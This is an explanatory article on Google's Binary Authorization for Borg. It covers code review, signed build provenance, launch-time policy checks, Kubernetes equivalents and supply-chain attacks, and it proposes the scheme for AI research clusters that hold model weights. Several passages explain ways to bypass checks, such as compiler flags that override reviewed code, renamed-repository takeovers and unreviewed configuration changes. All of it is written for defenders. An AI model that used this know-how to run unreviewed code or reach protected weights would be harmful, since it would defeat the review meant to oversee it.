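# Google's Binary Authorization for Borg as a model for requiring reviewed code on AI research clusters

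## Insider risk, Borg and the rule that production code must be reviewed

Binary Authorization for Borg (BAB) checks programs before they start on Borg, Google's internal system for scheduling and running programs across the machines in its data centres. Each program on Borg runs under an account that belongs to a service, such as Gmail, and that account determines which data the program can reach. BAB lets a program use the account only if its code and settings meet a policy that the service's owners have written. By default, the policy requires reviewed code from the company's official repository. BAB is meant to stop one employee, or a thief with one employee's credentials, from reaching private data by running their own program.

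### Jobs, containers and service identities

Gmail may run on thousands of machines at once. An engineer starts one of its programs by submitting a job to Borg, a request that names the program, its settings, and the processors and memory it needs. *Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg* (Verma, Pedrosa and colleagues, 2015) defines a job as one or more tasks that all run the same program, each in a container on some machine. A container packages a program with the files it needs and isolates it from other programs on the same machine. Borg picks the machines, installs the program and restarts tasks that fail, all within a cluster, which is a group of machines on one fast network inside a single building. Gmail's jobs should never go down, while batch jobs, which process some data and finish, last from a few seconds to a few days.

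To show a user their address book, a running Gmail job sends a request to Google Contacts, which must verify that the request comes from Gmail and not from another program on the network. When Borg starts a job, it issues cryptographic credentials for the service identity the job runs as, and the job presents them with its requests. The owner of Contacts lists the identities whose requests the service will answer. Several jobs may share one identity.

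Google acknowledges in its June 2024 overview of infrastructure security that the list alone would let Gmail request any user's contacts at any time. It therefore adds a short-lived ticket tied to the user Gmail is acting for, and Contacts returns only that user's data. The ticket limits what an honest Gmail job can fetch, but a rogue program that ran as Gmail and handled live traffic would presumably receive the tickets too.

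Borg runs too many jobs for people to inspect each one. In May 2019, engineers and automated systems submitted an average of 3,360 jobs an hour, close to one a second, to each of eight Borg clusters with 96,400 machines in total (Tirmazi, Barker and colleagues, 2020, *Borg*). The one cluster Google documented in 2011 averaged 964 an hour. Any human review therefore has to happen earlier, when someone changes the code, and the check at launch has to be automatic.

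Google's own figures for the whole of Borg are rounder. Its BAB paper of May 2024 describes "hundreds of thousands of jobs" on clusters of up to tens of thousands of machines, but Verma and colleagues used nearly the same words in 2015, so the phrase is better read as an order of magnitude from that year. In June 2014, Google (2014) reported more than 2 billion container launches a week. By November 2025 the figure had risen to more than 4 billion, according to *How Google Does It* (Lees and Chuvakin, 2025). One job can launch many containers, so these counts overstate how many separate decisions BAB has to make.

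### Why restricting employees' own access is not enough

Google defines insider risk in the BAB paper as the potential for an employee to use their knowledge or access maliciously, or for an outsider to do the same with an employee's stolen credentials. The definition in the June 2024 overview includes former employees, contractors and business partners, but not outsiders with stolen credentials. Stolen credentials matter a good deal for BAB because a check on programs works the same way whoever is using the account.

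Suppose Google forbids an engineer on the Gmail team to read users' mail, but the engineer's work requires starting Gmail jobs. The engineer could write a short program that copies mailboxes and submit it to Borg as a job under Gmail's identity. The mail store would receive valid Gmail credentials and return the mail. The restriction on the engineer's own account would have no effect, because the request would come from Gmail's identity.

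Google limits who may start jobs under a given identity to the employees who run the service, typically its site reliability engineers. This makes the group smaller, but each member still has the full power of the identity. Misuse also doesn't require new code. *Deploying Code*, a chapter by Spradlin, Lodato and colleagues in Google's book on secure systems, gives the example of a setting that tells a public-facing program which backend to use. Someone who points the program at a test version of the backend creates a serious security problem without changing the program's code. A rule that covered code but not settings would not prevent this.

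Google calls the underlying problem "unilateral access". According to the company's paper, BAB aims to ensure that employees acting alone can neither directly nor indirectly reach or affect user data without proper authorization and justification. The mailbox-copying program is an example of indirect access. The limit applies regardless of motive, whether the person is a malicious engineer, an attacker with a stolen account or someone who received too much access by mistake. Spradlin and colleagues add the well-meaning engineer who builds a program from a working copy that happens to contain unreviewed changes, and they treat this case as seriously as an attack.

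BAB covers access through programs, but an administrator who could log in to a production machine would not need a rogue job. Google has other controls for that, and its page about protecting production services describes a suite called No Persons, which removes human access to production systems in favour of automation, safe intermediary tools and audited emergency access. For the most basic services, even emergency access needs another employee's approval. A company that copied BAB but left administrators free to log in would still be exposed to insiders who logged in directly.

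In a December 2019 blog post, Google described BAB as a move from "job identity" to "code identity". Under job identity, anyone who trusts Gmail's account also indirectly trusts every person allowed to use it. Code identity instead means trusting a particular piece of reviewed code, which nobody can change without getting approval again. The Gmail account keeps the same permissions, but fewer programs can use them. Spradlin and colleagues argue that checking who started a deployment is insufficient because that person may be mistaken or malicious, so the production environment should check what they are deploying.

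Requiring a second engineer's approval gives limited protection. Two colluding employees can get past it, as can an attacker who controls two accounts. A reviewer may also approve a change without understanding it, which Spradlin and colleagues call rubber-stamping. They claim only that review makes an attack harder and more likely to be caught, because the attacker must write something that looks innocent to a colleague. For outside code, Google checks that an imported change is appropriate, but often has no comparable review of each change that external developers made.

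### The rule and the four steps behind it

By default, a job may run under a service identity only if its code comes from a specified place in Google's source repository, Google's build system produced the program from that code and recorded that it did, and the job's settings were submitted through the same process as the code. Google says submission "generally implies" review. Each service has its own policy, and changing the policy is itself a code change that needs review. Google requires BAB protection for identities that can reach user data or other sensitive information. Services without such access may have looser policies, and an emergency override exists.

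Google's documents are not quite consistent on testing. In its June 2024 overview, Google says its infrastructure requires programs to be built from source code that engineers have reviewed, checked in and tested. The BAB paper, published a month earlier, does not list testing among its default requirements, and the 2019 post includes "tested code" only as an example of what a policy can check. It is safer to assume that review is the default and that testing depends on the service.

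Four steps in Google's development process make the rule enforceable, starting with code review. Most of Google's source code is in one central repository, so Google can enforce review in one place. Every change there needs approval from at least one engineer other than its author, and the owners of the affected system must agree.

The second step is the verifiable build. A locked-down system that the person requesting the build cannot tamper with turns the source into a runnable program and signs a record of what went into it, known as provenance. Without that record, nobody could tell whether a program came from the reviewed code or from an engineer's laptop.

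Google also deploys its software in containers, which it treats as immutable. To change a program, engineers build a new image and redeploy it rather than patching the running copy. Every change therefore passes through the point where Borg starts jobs, so a check there can catch it.

The last step enforces the check through service identity. Borg issues credentials to a job only after the job has met the policy, so a program that fails cannot pass itself off as Gmail to other services. A company that identified callers by network address would find it much harder to prevent this kind of impersonation, because an address shows where a request comes from but not which program sent it.

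AI companies run their own research clusters, where the most valuable thing a job can reach may be a set of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. A researcher who can start any program under an identity that can read the weights is in the same position as the engineer who can start any program as Gmail, and so is an AI agent working with that researcher's permissions. Google's phrase "any other sensitive information" is broad enough to cover weights, though the BAB paper does not mention them. The paper also exempts iterative machine-learning work from human review before deployment and relies on alternative controls instead.

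### What Google has published, and what it has not

Google used BAB for years before publishing a detailed account of it. In *Introducing SLSA, an End-to-End Framework for Supply Chain Integrity* (June 2021), the company wrote that the system had been in use for "8+ years", which puts its start at about 2013. The first detailed account came in December 2019, with the white paper *Binary Authorization for Borg: how Google verifies code provenance and implements code identity* and a blog post announcing it. Google released a companion paper at the same time on BeyondProd, its wider security model for services that do not trust one another by default. In *BeyondProd*, Kaczorowski and Baker present BAB as one of the controls within that model.

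Long (2021) summarises the white paper and quotes some of its original wording in *How to Ensure Software Provenance. Just like Google*. Long's company, Kosli, sells software for similar checks, so the summary is partly an advertisement. According to one quotation, Google then described the threat as staff misusing their knowledge or access, which "includes running an unauthorized job". Long also lists three ways of applying a policy, including one that only audits, while Google's 2024 text lists two.

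The May 2024 revision is the fullest current description of BAB. By then, Google had incorporated BAB's main ideas into SLSA, an open specification for proving where software comes from, and had extended the check to some systems outside Borg. According to the revision, every Borg service must have a policy, but that policy may require only that code be traceable, and for some services it may switch BAB off. This clarifies the 2021 post's claim that BAB is "mandatory for all of Google's production workloads".

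Lees and Chuvakin's November 2025 article is the most recent account and the hardest to use. It uses the name Binary Authorization for both Google's internal system and the product that Google Cloud sells, and it mixes Google's own experience with advice to customers. For example, it describes a policy that requires a clean vulnerability scan, but it is unclear whether Google applies that policy to its own jobs.

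Google has documented BAB's design fairly well. Its accounts over six years, written for different readers, are largely consistent and detailed enough for others to build on. The evidence on results is much thinner. Google wrote in 2019 that BAB had allowed it to reduce insider risk and prevent possible attacks, but it gave no figures. Neither the 2019 post, the 2024 paper nor the 2025 article reports how many jobs BAB has refused, how often staff use the emergency override or how many services run under a looser policy, and none cites an independent measurement. Google has shown that it can share data about Borg. Several hundred researchers have worked with the 2011 trace, and Tirmazi and colleagues, from Google and universities, analysed the 2019 trace. Those traces record how Borg schedules jobs and contain no data on BAB's decisions.

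The missing override rate matters most to anyone thinking of copying the system. Google calls the override a last resort and describes opt-outs from blocking as rare. Those descriptions would fit one override in a hundred thousand launches or, at a stretch, one in a hundred. At Borg's 2019 submission rate, one in a hundred would mean more than thirty unreviewed jobs an hour in every cluster.

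## Proving that a program was built from reviewed source

Borg can refuse unreviewed code only if it has reliable evidence of where a program's code came from. Google relies on two systems that no single engineer should be able to alter. The source repository holds the approvals for each change, and the build system signs a record linking the finished program to one version of the source. If someone can falsify the records in either system, an unreviewed program can pass the check at launch.

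### Two people for every change

Google can enforce review in one place because it has a central repository. A company with many repositories has to set the same rule in each and notice when somebody switches it off. GitHub and GitLab let an administrator require a number of approvals before a change is merged. Spradlin and colleagues say review must be mandatory because an attacker would skip it if it were optional. They also advise looking for every way an administrator could make a change without review, such as editing the build configuration directly or logging in to the build machine.

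The strictest level of SLSA's *Source*, part of the open specification that grew partly out of BAB, addresses several small gaps that can defeat a review rule. Two trusted people must agree to each change, either an author and a reviewer or two reviewers. Their approval covers only the final version, so an author can't get a harmless draft approved and then add a harmful line. The approval also applies to only one repository and branch, so moving reviewed code elsewhere generally requires a new review. The specification defines trusted people as human, so a change written by an AI agent would need two human reviewers unless the organisation granted the agent an exception.

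Even a review rule without gaps cannot stop collusion or rubber-stamping. Neither Google's paper nor the chapter by Spradlin and colleagues estimates how often a reviewer would catch a deliberately disguised change. An attacker may also bypass review by taking over the repository. SLSA cites an attack on the PHP programming language, in which someone broke into the project's own source server and inserted two malicious changes.

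### What the build record contains

A build system turns the code in the repository into a program. Anyone who has only the program would have to reverse-engineer it to learn what it does, which Spradlin and colleagues consider too much work to be practical, even for someone investigating an incident. Provenance avoids this by recording how the program was built.

| Field | What it records | Why it is there |
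|---|---|---|
| Signature | A cryptographic seal made with the build system's key | Without it, anyone could write a record for their own program |
| Output | A hash of each file produced, meaning a short value computed from the contents | It ties the record to one exact file, because any edit changes the hash |
| Sources | The repository and the exact version of the code | It links the program to code that people reviewed |
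| Dependencies | Libraries, compilers and build tools from outside the source | Each of them can change the program |
| Command | The instruction that started the build | Its options can change the program too |
| Environment | Other conditions, such as the processor type | Someone may need to repeat the build later |

Spradlin and colleagues treat only the signature and the output as strictly required. A company can leave out a field whose value never varies, as the Debian operating system does with its build command. They also recommend a timestamp and a format version, so that a company can invalidate old builds. The record is useful only while the source it points to exists. Google keeps the readable source for at least 18 months, even for code that nobody submitted.

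The command is on the list because reviewed source does not fully determine what a program does. GCC, a widely used compiler, accepts a flag, -D, that replaces a name in the source with other text before compiling. Suppose the reviewed code calls a function named "is_authorized" before it opens a mailbox. Someone who controls the flags could make the compiler replace every such call with the value 1, which the program treats as "yes". The program would then open any mailbox, even though the reviewer had approved every line and the provenance correctly listed the repository and version.

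To prevent this, the build system can reject flags from the person requesting the build, or the flags can live in the source tree, where reviewers see them. If neither is done, the check at launch has to inspect the recorded command, which is why Spradlin and colleagues suggest storing it in a structured form that software can parse. Letting users choose their own compiler creates the same problem.

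### Checking the record

Spradlin and colleagues work through a rule that accepts a container image only if the build used the GitHub repository mysql/mysql-server, the home of a popular database. In their example, the build system signs its provenance with one key. Each record contains the hash of the image and the address of the source repository. The checker then takes three steps:

1. It verifies the signature with the build system's key. Without this step, an attacker could forge a record.
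2. It computes the hash of the image and compares it with the hash in the record. Without this step, an attacker could attach a genuine record for a good image to a bad one.
3. It confirms that the source address is exactly that of mysql/mysql-server. Without this step, an attacker could have the official build system build from a repository of their own and would get a genuine record for the result.

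The service's policy supplies only the last comparison, and the other two are the same for every program. The example rule does not check the branch or any evidence of review, so a build from an unreviewed branch of the right repository would pass.

It also assumes that a repository's address always refers to the same repository. Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026) describes how that assumption failed at npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. Maintainers could authorise a GitHub repository to publish a package, and npm identified the repository by name. If a maintainer later renamed or deleted the repository, its old name could become free, and whoever registered it could publish new versions of the package. Those versions carried valid provenance, because the attacker's repository had the expected name. GitHub also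 sent npm each repository's permanent number, but npm did not check it. GitHub, which owns npm, has since shipped fixes. A policy should therefore match an identifier that nobody else can acquire. Google's rule partly avoids the problem because it refers to a location inside a repository that Google controls.

With provenance, the build system signs everything with one key, and each service's policy lists the repository it accepts, so an auditor can read the rule in one place. A company could instead give each repository its own signing key and trust any program with the right signature. The build system would then have to choose the correct key every time, and Spradlin and colleagues point out that it is hard to verify that its configuration does so.

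### Trusting the build

All three steps can succeed on a false record if someone has tampered with the build system. Spradlin and colleagues call a build verifiable when its provenance is trustworthy, and describe three designs for verifiable builds.

With a trusted build service, the company builds each program once, on a system it has locked down, and accepts that system's signature. Alternatively, the checker itself rebuilds the program from the recorded source and command, then compares its copy with the original bit for bit. This removes the need to trust anyone else's build machine, but builds often take minutes or hours, while a launch decision often has to take milliseconds. The build must also be reproducible, meaning that the same inputs always give an identical file, which timestamps and file ordering often prevent. With a rebuilding service, several parties rebuild each new version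 of a package in advance and publish their results, and the checker accepts the program if enough of them agree. Debian uses this design, which suits projects where a central authority is impractical or unwelcome.

Google uses a trusted build service for its internal programs. The service builds each program only once, and the build does not need to be reproducible. Because Google is a single company, it has a central authority that everyone inside already has to trust.

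The drawback of a trusted build service is that the proof then depends on one system. Attackers who compromised the build platform of the software company SolarWinds installed an implant that added malicious behaviour during each build. A trusted build service compromised this way would sign the altered programs, whereas an independent rebuild could reveal that they did not match the source. Spradlin and colleagues consider reproducible builds useful even when they are not required for launch, because investigators can repeat a build after an incident.

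Rebuilding has had mixed success on public packages. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (Solarin, Kalu and colleagues, 2026) tried to reproduce the published files of 34,005 packages from four registries, using only public information. Roughly 53 to 87 per cent of the rebuilds that finished matched, depending on the registry. These rates are generous because they exclude unfinished rebuilds and allow packaging differences that do not affect the code. The biggest obstacle was working out which version of the source the publisher had used. A company that keeps its own provenance would not have that problem, so the figures probably understate what an internal rebuilding system could achieve.

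### Keeping the signing key away from the build

A build runs commands that ordinary engineers write, including scripts that compile code, generate files or run tests. Spradlin and colleagues describe this as letting users run arbitrary code on the build system by design. A malicious build script with enough access could steal the signing key and use it to sign anything. It could also put false information in the provenance, interfere with a concurrent build, or alter the system in a way that changes later builds.

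Their remedy is to split the work between two environments. A trusted program, the orchestrator, prepares a clean environment, starts the build and signs the provenance when the build ends. The engineers' commands run in a sandbox on the same machine or on a separate machine, with no access to the signing key or any other special privilege. Google says its own build system is hardened this way, so that one build cannot influence another or compromise its provenance.

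The build's inputs need protection as well. If a script downloads a library over an unprotected connection, an attacker on the network can replace it, and the provenance may not list what the build used. In a hermetic build, the engineer declares all inputs in advance, and only the orchestrator fetches them. The source code then specifies the compiler, so a reviewer sees that choice.

A build can be reproducible for a time without being hermetic. One that fetches the latest version of a library may give identical results twice in one afternoon, but it is not hermetic, because the result will change when the library does.

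*Analyzing Challenges in Deployment of the SLSA Framework* (Tamanna et al., 2024) cites a 2023 industry survey in which more than half of the participants had difficulty with certain practices, including hermetic builds.

### The empty-file failure

Google's first system for storing provenance caused trouble when jobs started. The build system uploaded a provenance record to a database after each build. When someone started a job, the policy check looked up records by the hash of each file. This mostly worked, but a hash identifies a file's contents, not the build that produced them. Engineers could build the same file many times, and each build added another record under the same hash.

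The worst case was the empty file. Many unrelated builds produce one, and all empty files have the same hash, so Google's database held millions of records for that hash. The checker needed only one passing record, but the time it took to find one grew with the number of records. Spradlin and colleagues report that checks exceeded the 100-millisecond target by several orders of magnitude, and even three orders would mean 100 seconds.

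When no record passed, the system reported only that none of 497,129 records met the policy. A useful message would have given the engineer the source location in the record and the location the policy required. Provenance uploads could also fail silently. The check would then refuse the job, and the engineer had no way to see why. Google could have made each build wait for its upload to succeed, but that would have made the build system less reliable.

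To fix this, Spradlin and colleagues recommend sending the provenance along with the program, so that the checker reads one record and needs no database. This makes the check fast and allows specific error messages. In Kubernetes, a widely used open-source system for running containers, an engineer can attach the record to the launch request. A company building a checker today can avoid the problem by starting with this design.

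### Code from outside the company

Much of the code a modern program runs is written outside the company. Google checks imported code less strictly, and may look, for example, at whether a change is the latest version. Once the code is in Google's repository, it counts as submitted. The build system will produce accurate provenance for it, and a default policy will let it run.

That check offers little protection against a hijacked release, which may well be the latest version. On 31 March 2026, an attacker used the lead maintainer's compromised npm account to publish two malicious versions of axios, a popular JavaScript library for web requests. A malicious package can also have valid provenance. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* describes a September 2026 attack on another npm package. The attacker, who could already write to the project's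 main branch, altered the release process to publish automatically, and the malicious version came out with valid provenance. CloudSEK, the security company that investigated, found that the provenance correctly identified the attacker's own change. The attacker needed only one account, so a mandatory second reviewer might have stopped the release.

Waiting a day before accepting a new release may help more than checking signatures. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, reconstructed 12 attacks in which someone published malicious packages with stolen credentials. A rule that refused any release less than one day old would have kept out 36 of the 41 malicious versions. A rule that refused any release with weaker provenance than an earlier one did much worse. In a broader count of attacked npm packages, only 17.5 per cent had earlier provenance evidence to compare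 against, and attackers could have evaded most of the refusals by adding evidence of their own. However, the waiting rule was tested only on attacks that somebody noticed, and it would also delay urgent security fixes.

Google advises companies to keep a repository of all the outside code they use and to vet it regularly. AI agents will make this harder. Bloom Security, which found the npm flaw, estimates that coding agents install close to 350 packages a month on a typical developer machine, usually without anyone reviewing them. The estimate comes from systems Bloom monitors at dozens of organisations and may not be representative, but even a fraction of that number would overwhelm manual vetting.

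### SLSA, the open version of these ideas

Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is a specification that lists BAB as its case study for use inside one organisation. The current version, 1.2, was released in November 2025 (SLSA, 2025). It has two tracks, one for how a company builds its software and one for how it manages the source.

| Level | Build track | Source track |
|---|---|---|
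| 1 | Provenance exists, but may be unsigned | The code is under version control |
| 2 | A hosted build platform generates and signs provenance | The repository preserves its history and records who changed what |
| 3 | Builds cannot influence one another or reach the signing key | The repository enforces the organisation's own rules on protected branches |
| 4 | No such level | Two trusted people review every change to protected branches |

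SLSA's *Build* describes level 1 provenance as trivial to forge. Level 2 is meant to deter people who have something to lose, such as employees who could be fired, although an attack may still be easy. Only level 3 is meant to resist tampering during the build by insiders or people with stolen credentials. A company that wants something close to BAB's default requirement for code would need build level 3 and source level 4. It could reach them in stages, because the source levels apply only from when a branch adopts them and don't cover older code.

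According to Tamanna and colleagues, the 2021 version of the specification included two-party review and hermetic builds, and version 1.0, released in April 2023, kept only the build track. Version 1.2 restored the source requirements, but the build levels still do not require hermetic builds. Tracks for dependencies and for the machines that run builds are in development.

Proof of review is also less standardised than proof of the build. SLSA recommends a format for build provenance but lets each repository system decide how to record the details of reviews. It defines a short summary that states a source level, but the permitted values stop at level 3, which leaves two-party review without a standard machine-readable label. This omission looks like an oversight. SLSA also rates a program separately from its dependencies, so a program at build level 3 can include libraries that meet no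 level.

Public data on the adoption of signed provenance covers published packages, not what companies require of their own programs. The results depend heavily on which packages the researchers counted. Solarin and colleagues found signed provenance on only 2.0 to 6.6 per cent of packages across four registries. Santos-Grueiro found it on 43 per cent of sampled npm packages and 40 per cent of those on PyPI, the Python registry. His main samples included only packages with at least four releases in about two and a half years, and he counted a package if any of its releases had provenance. Solarin and colleagues looked at the latest release. Provenance is evidently much more common among active projects than among packages overall.

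Tamanna and colleagues analysed 1,523 GitHub discussions of SLSA from 2021 to 2023 to learn why adoption is slow. About 59 per cent concerned complex implementation, such as the effort of generating provenance and checks that delay code submission. The people in those discussions were already trying to use SLSA or working on it, so the study cannot show why others never started. For *An Industry Interview Study of Software Signing for Supply Chain Security* (2024), Kalu, Singla and colleagues interviewed 18 security practitioners at 13 organisations, who disagreed about how much signing matters. Major attacks such as SolarWinds appeared to have had little effect on whether their organisations adopted signing.

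## Checking each job against a policy before it starts

Signed provenance stops nobody until some system refuses programs that lack it. On Borg, that system is BAB.

### Who writes the policy, and why it belongs to an identity

The owners of a service write its policy when they first set the service up on Borg. Google calls this the service-specific policy, and every job that runs as the service's identity must meet it.

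A second engineer must approve any change to the policy. Otherwise, an engineer could edit Gmail's policy to accept code from another folder, start a mailbox-copying program as Gmail, and then change the policy back. BAB would let the program run because it met the policy in force when it started.

Google attaches the policy to the identity a job runs as, not to the program, because it is hard to write comprehensive rules for software without knowing where it will run and what data it will reach. For example, a mail program that is fairly harmless with invented test messages is dangerous with real ones. Google therefore applies the policy when a job starts and when it accesses data, but not when the program is built.

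Google's *Application Layer Transport Security* (2017) describes ALTS, the system that Google's services use to authenticate one another and encrypt their traffic. This older design document gives the example of a team that both develops and runs a service, with separate identities for production and development. Site reliability engineers launch the production version, while developers can build and launch the development version themselves. Production services do not trust the development identities, so developers can try out unreviewed code without gaining access to production data, and the development identity can have a looser policy.

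### The default requirements and the weaker settings

The default policy breaks down into three requirements:

- **Auditable code.** Provenance links the container image to source code that a person can read.
- **Submitted code.** That source is checked in at a specified location in Google's repository.
- **Submitted configuration.** Settings supplied at launch go through the same review as code, so nobody can change a flag or an argument alone.

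Code can be auditable without being submitted. Suppose an engineer writes a program in a private working copy and builds it with Google's build system. The provenance correctly identifies the source, and Google's 18-month retention rule covers that source even though it was never submitted. A policy that required only auditable code would let the program run, although nobody else had read it. Investigators could later find out what it did. The prospect of an investigation might deter an employee who expects to be identified, but it would do less to deter an outsider using the employee's account, and the policy would not stop anyone who went ahead with a theft.

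The configuration requirement may be the hardest to introduce. Spradlin and colleagues observe that engineers who would never ship a program built from locally modified code often change a setting without saving it to version control, let alone requesting a review. They also concede that a company cannot treat all configuration as code. If a job reads some settings while running, changes to those settings bypass the check at launch, and protecting them often requires a separate approval system.

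Reviewed code can still be unsafe. An engineer could launch an old version with a known vulnerability, and it would meet all three default requirements. Spradlin and colleagues suggest that a policy could also require a sufficiently recent version, a recent security scan or passing tests. It could also exclude test programs from production. Google (2019) gives a similar example, in which BAB checks whether the code was intended for that deployment.

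Services that cannot reach sensitive data can use looser policies, which may require only auditable code or turn BAB off. In rare cases, other services can use them with an approved exception. Quality-assurance and development jobs without access to sensitive data also run with fewer controls.

A weak policy becomes a problem if someone later gives the identity access to real data. Google lets data owners guard against this by allowing only jobs that meet particular BAB requirements to read their data. It also publishes data internally on how well each service conforms, which gives teams common terms for what they expect of one another. Spradlin and colleagues recommend protecting the permissions too, by treating the list of who may read a storage bucket as configuration that only the deployment process can change.

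### From job request to certificate

Google's papers on BAB and ALTS together describe what happens when someone starts a job:

1. An engineer or an automated system submits a job to Borg, specifying its container images, its settings and the identity it should run as.
2. Borg's central controller, which Google now calls Borg Prime, verifies that the submitter may run jobs as that identity.
3. The controller consults BAB, which checks the job's code and settings against the identity's policy.
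4. If the job passes, the controller assigns it to a machine and sends that machine a certificate and a private key for the job over an encrypted connection.
5. The job uses the certificate to prove its identity whenever it calls another service.

The papers do not make clear whether the second step always comes before the third, but a job has to pass both.

Withholding the certificate matters as much as refusing to start the job. An attacker might get a program running on one of Google's machines without using Borg, for example by exploiting a bug, but the program could not get mail from the mail store without a Gmail certificate. If Google kept Gmail's credentials in a file that engineers could read, refusing the job would achieve little, because an engineer could copy the file and request the mail from a laptop.

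The certificate also means that other services don't have to check the caller's code. When a program requests user data, the storage service verifies that the caller's certificate is valid and unrevoked. According to Google, a valid certificate implies that the caller is on a trusted machine and has passed BAB. The storage service then checks whether that identity and that user are allowed to access the data.

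A certificate does not guarantee that a job is running only reviewed code. A job presumably still gets one if the policy for its identity turns BAB off, or if someone starts it with the emergency override. An attacker who takes over a running Gmail job through a flaw in its code would also hold a genuine certificate, since BAB checks what a job is made of, not how it behaves afterwards.

An attacker might try to get a certificate from somewhere other than Borg, so every production machine holds a list of which issuers may create certificates for which identities. In Google's example, an employee called Mallory wants to impersonate an identity that can reconfigure the network. She gets the central signing service to sign a certificate for that identity, but the certificate names her as its issuer. When she presents it, the service she is trying to reach checks the list and rejects the connection.

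All of this depends on the controller, because anyone who took it over could presumably issue certificates without consulting BAB. Google says it tightly controls the systems that enforce BAB, using automated and manual checks, but gives no details.

### Two jobs with the same program

Suppose the policy for Gmail's production identity has the three default requirements. A site reliability engineer submits a job with a reviewed program and the settings in the repository. Later, the engineer submits the same program with an extra command-line flag, --log_message_text=true. The developers added this flag for testing, and it copies the text of every email into a log that many employees can read.

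| Check | Job with the submitted settings | Same program with the extra flag |
|---|---|---|
| Submitter may use the identity | Pass | Pass |
| Code is auditable | Pass | Pass |
| Code is submitted | Pass | Pass |
| Configuration is submitted | Pass | Fail |
| Result | Job starts and gets a certificate | Job does not start and gets no certificate |

The two programs are byte-for-byte identical, so their hashes and provenance are the same. A check of the code alone would accept both jobs. The reviewers approved a program that contains the flag, but they never approved using it in production.

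The first engineer should not notice the check. A helpful refusal of the second job would read something like: "--log_message_text=true is not in the submitted configuration for gmail-prod. Remove the flag, or submit the change for review." This message identifies the setting that caused the failure and gives two ways to fix it.

If the engineer had run the same program with the same flag under Gmail's development identity, a looser policy could have allowed it. The log would then have contained only test messages, because the production mail store does not trust the development identity.

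### Choke points

A policy check is useful only if every job has to go through it. Spradlin and colleagues use the term "choke point" for a place that all jobs must pass through, and they explain it with Kubernetes, which Borg inspired. A Kubernetes cluster has worker machines that run containers and a control plane that receives requests and decides where the containers run, so the control plane is the natural place for the check.

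The control plane can enforce the policy on every job only if workers accept instructions from nowhere else. Otherwise, an attacker who can contact a worker directly can tell it to run a container without a policy check. A company that cannot modify its control plane can put a proxy in front of it to make the policy decision, but the control plane must then reject requests that do not come through the proxy.

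Some software, including the operating system and Kubernetes itself, has to reach the workers by another route. Spradlin and colleagues point out that this route needs its own enforcement, probably of a completely different kind. Google checks the signatures on its machines' startup software and operating system kernel, and only a machine that passes can receive certificates for the jobs it hosts. If a company checked jobs but let any administrator replace the software on its workers, administrators could still bypass the policy.

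### How Kubernetes does the same job

Kubernetes lets a company add its own check through an admission webhook, a program that the control plane contacts over HTTP before accepting a request. Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control* describes two types. Mutating webhooks run first and can change the request, for example to fill in default settings. Validating webhooks run after all the changes and can reject it. A policy check should therefore be a validating webhook, since otherwise another webhook could replace the container image after the check had approved it.

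Google sells a similar check for its hosted version of Kubernetes. Guo introduced the beta version in *Deploy only what you trust* and argued that restricting who may deploy does not scale to companies that deploy hundreds of times a day across dozens of teams. When Kubernetes creates a pod, a group of one or more containers that run together, the check looks for signatures showing that the container image passed the required stages, such as the build and the quality tests. At the beta launch, customers could set a policy for each project or cluster, which is coarser than BAB's separate policy for each service identity.

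Customers could also exempt images by name or by hash, mainly to allow software from outside the company. An exemption by hash covers one exact image, but one by name covers any image with that name, so it is only as safe as the controls on who can publish under the name.

*Kube-Policies BinauthZ* describes how Block, a financial services company, built its own check by extending the admission webhook it already used to enforce security settings. Block did not want a second webhook in the path of every deployment, because a failure in either one could stop the whole cluster. It also wanted to avoid paying a vendor for each machine.

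Block checks pods rather than the many kinds of Kubernetes object that create them. Deployments, scheduled jobs and other objects each store their image addresses in a different place, so code that searched them all would need constant updating. Since these objects all eventually create pods, checking the pod covers everything that runs.

When Kubernetes is about to create a pod, Block's policy collects the addresses of its images and skips any that have an exception or come from an exempt repository. For each remaining address, the extension looks up the expected signing key, fetches the image's signature and verifies it. It then returns the signed details of the build, including the repository, the branch and the build system, and the policy checks whether they are acceptable. Block's tests require the check to reject an image with a valid signature from the wrong build system's key, and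 one signed with the right key but with incorrect build details.

Speed was a problem because one deployment can create many pods within seconds, and each verification involves calls to two Amazon services. Block allows ten seconds for a whole request, verifies the images in parallel and caches each result for an hour under the image's address. Caching by address is safe if the address contains the image's hash, as it does in Block's example. If an address can be pointed at a new image, the check could accept the new image until the old result expires.

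Block's extension would accept both of the Gmail jobs described above, because it receives only the addresses of the images. Block has separate policies for security settings, but it does not describe a rule that a pod's settings must match a reviewed file. A general ban on dangerous settings would probably not catch a logging flag that only one program understands. Spradlin and colleagues suggest that the deployment process accept only configuration files that come from version control and that a second person has reviewed. This works only if engineers cannot send their own files to the cluster.

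Block also chooses the signing key according to where an image is stored, whereas BAB starts from the identity the job wants to use. Under Block's basic check, a properly signed image from one team could pass in a pod that runs with another team's permissions, unless a further rule ties the image to those permissions. BAB's default policy prevents this by requiring the code to come from the location specified in the identity's own policy.

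### One policy per job, in a simple language

Spradlin and colleagues recommend that exactly one policy apply to any job. If two policies applied, engineers would need to know whether a job had to pass both or only one. If passing one were enough, anyone who could add a lenient policy could use it to get around a strict one.

A company may still want rules that cover everybody. Spradlin and colleagues suggest a meta-policy, which checks individual policies rather than jobs. For example, it could require that every policy for an identity with access to user data accept only submitted code. If an owner tried to weaken such a policy, the change would fail the meta-policy, and each job would still be checked against only one set of rules at launch. Google's cloud product offers something similar. Lees and Chuvakin say customers can make certain signatures mandatory in every policy, and they recommend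 that a central team manage the overall framework while development teams add their own checks.

They also advise writing policies for a whole part of the organisation rather than for individual existing systems, so that the policies cover new projects from the start. Google's internal system gets a similar result by requiring each new service to have a policy.

Google abandoned an early prototype with a flexible policy language because it could not produce error messages that engineers could act on, and replaced it with a very limited language. Spradlin and colleagues do not describe either language, but a limited one probably makes failures easier to explain. The checker can report which value did not match if a policy only lists expected values, but when a policy can combine conditions freely, a job may fail because of several conditions together, and there may be no single change to recommend.

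They give the example of a program built from the wrong place. The engineer can either rebuild it from the right location or change the policy to allow the new one, and the message should offer both options. Block's list of failures adds a distinction that Google's example does not cover. Some refusals mean there is something wrong with the image, while others mean that the check could not finish because a service it depends on was slow or unavailable. Useful messages for these cases might read as follows:

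| What happened | Message |
|---|---|
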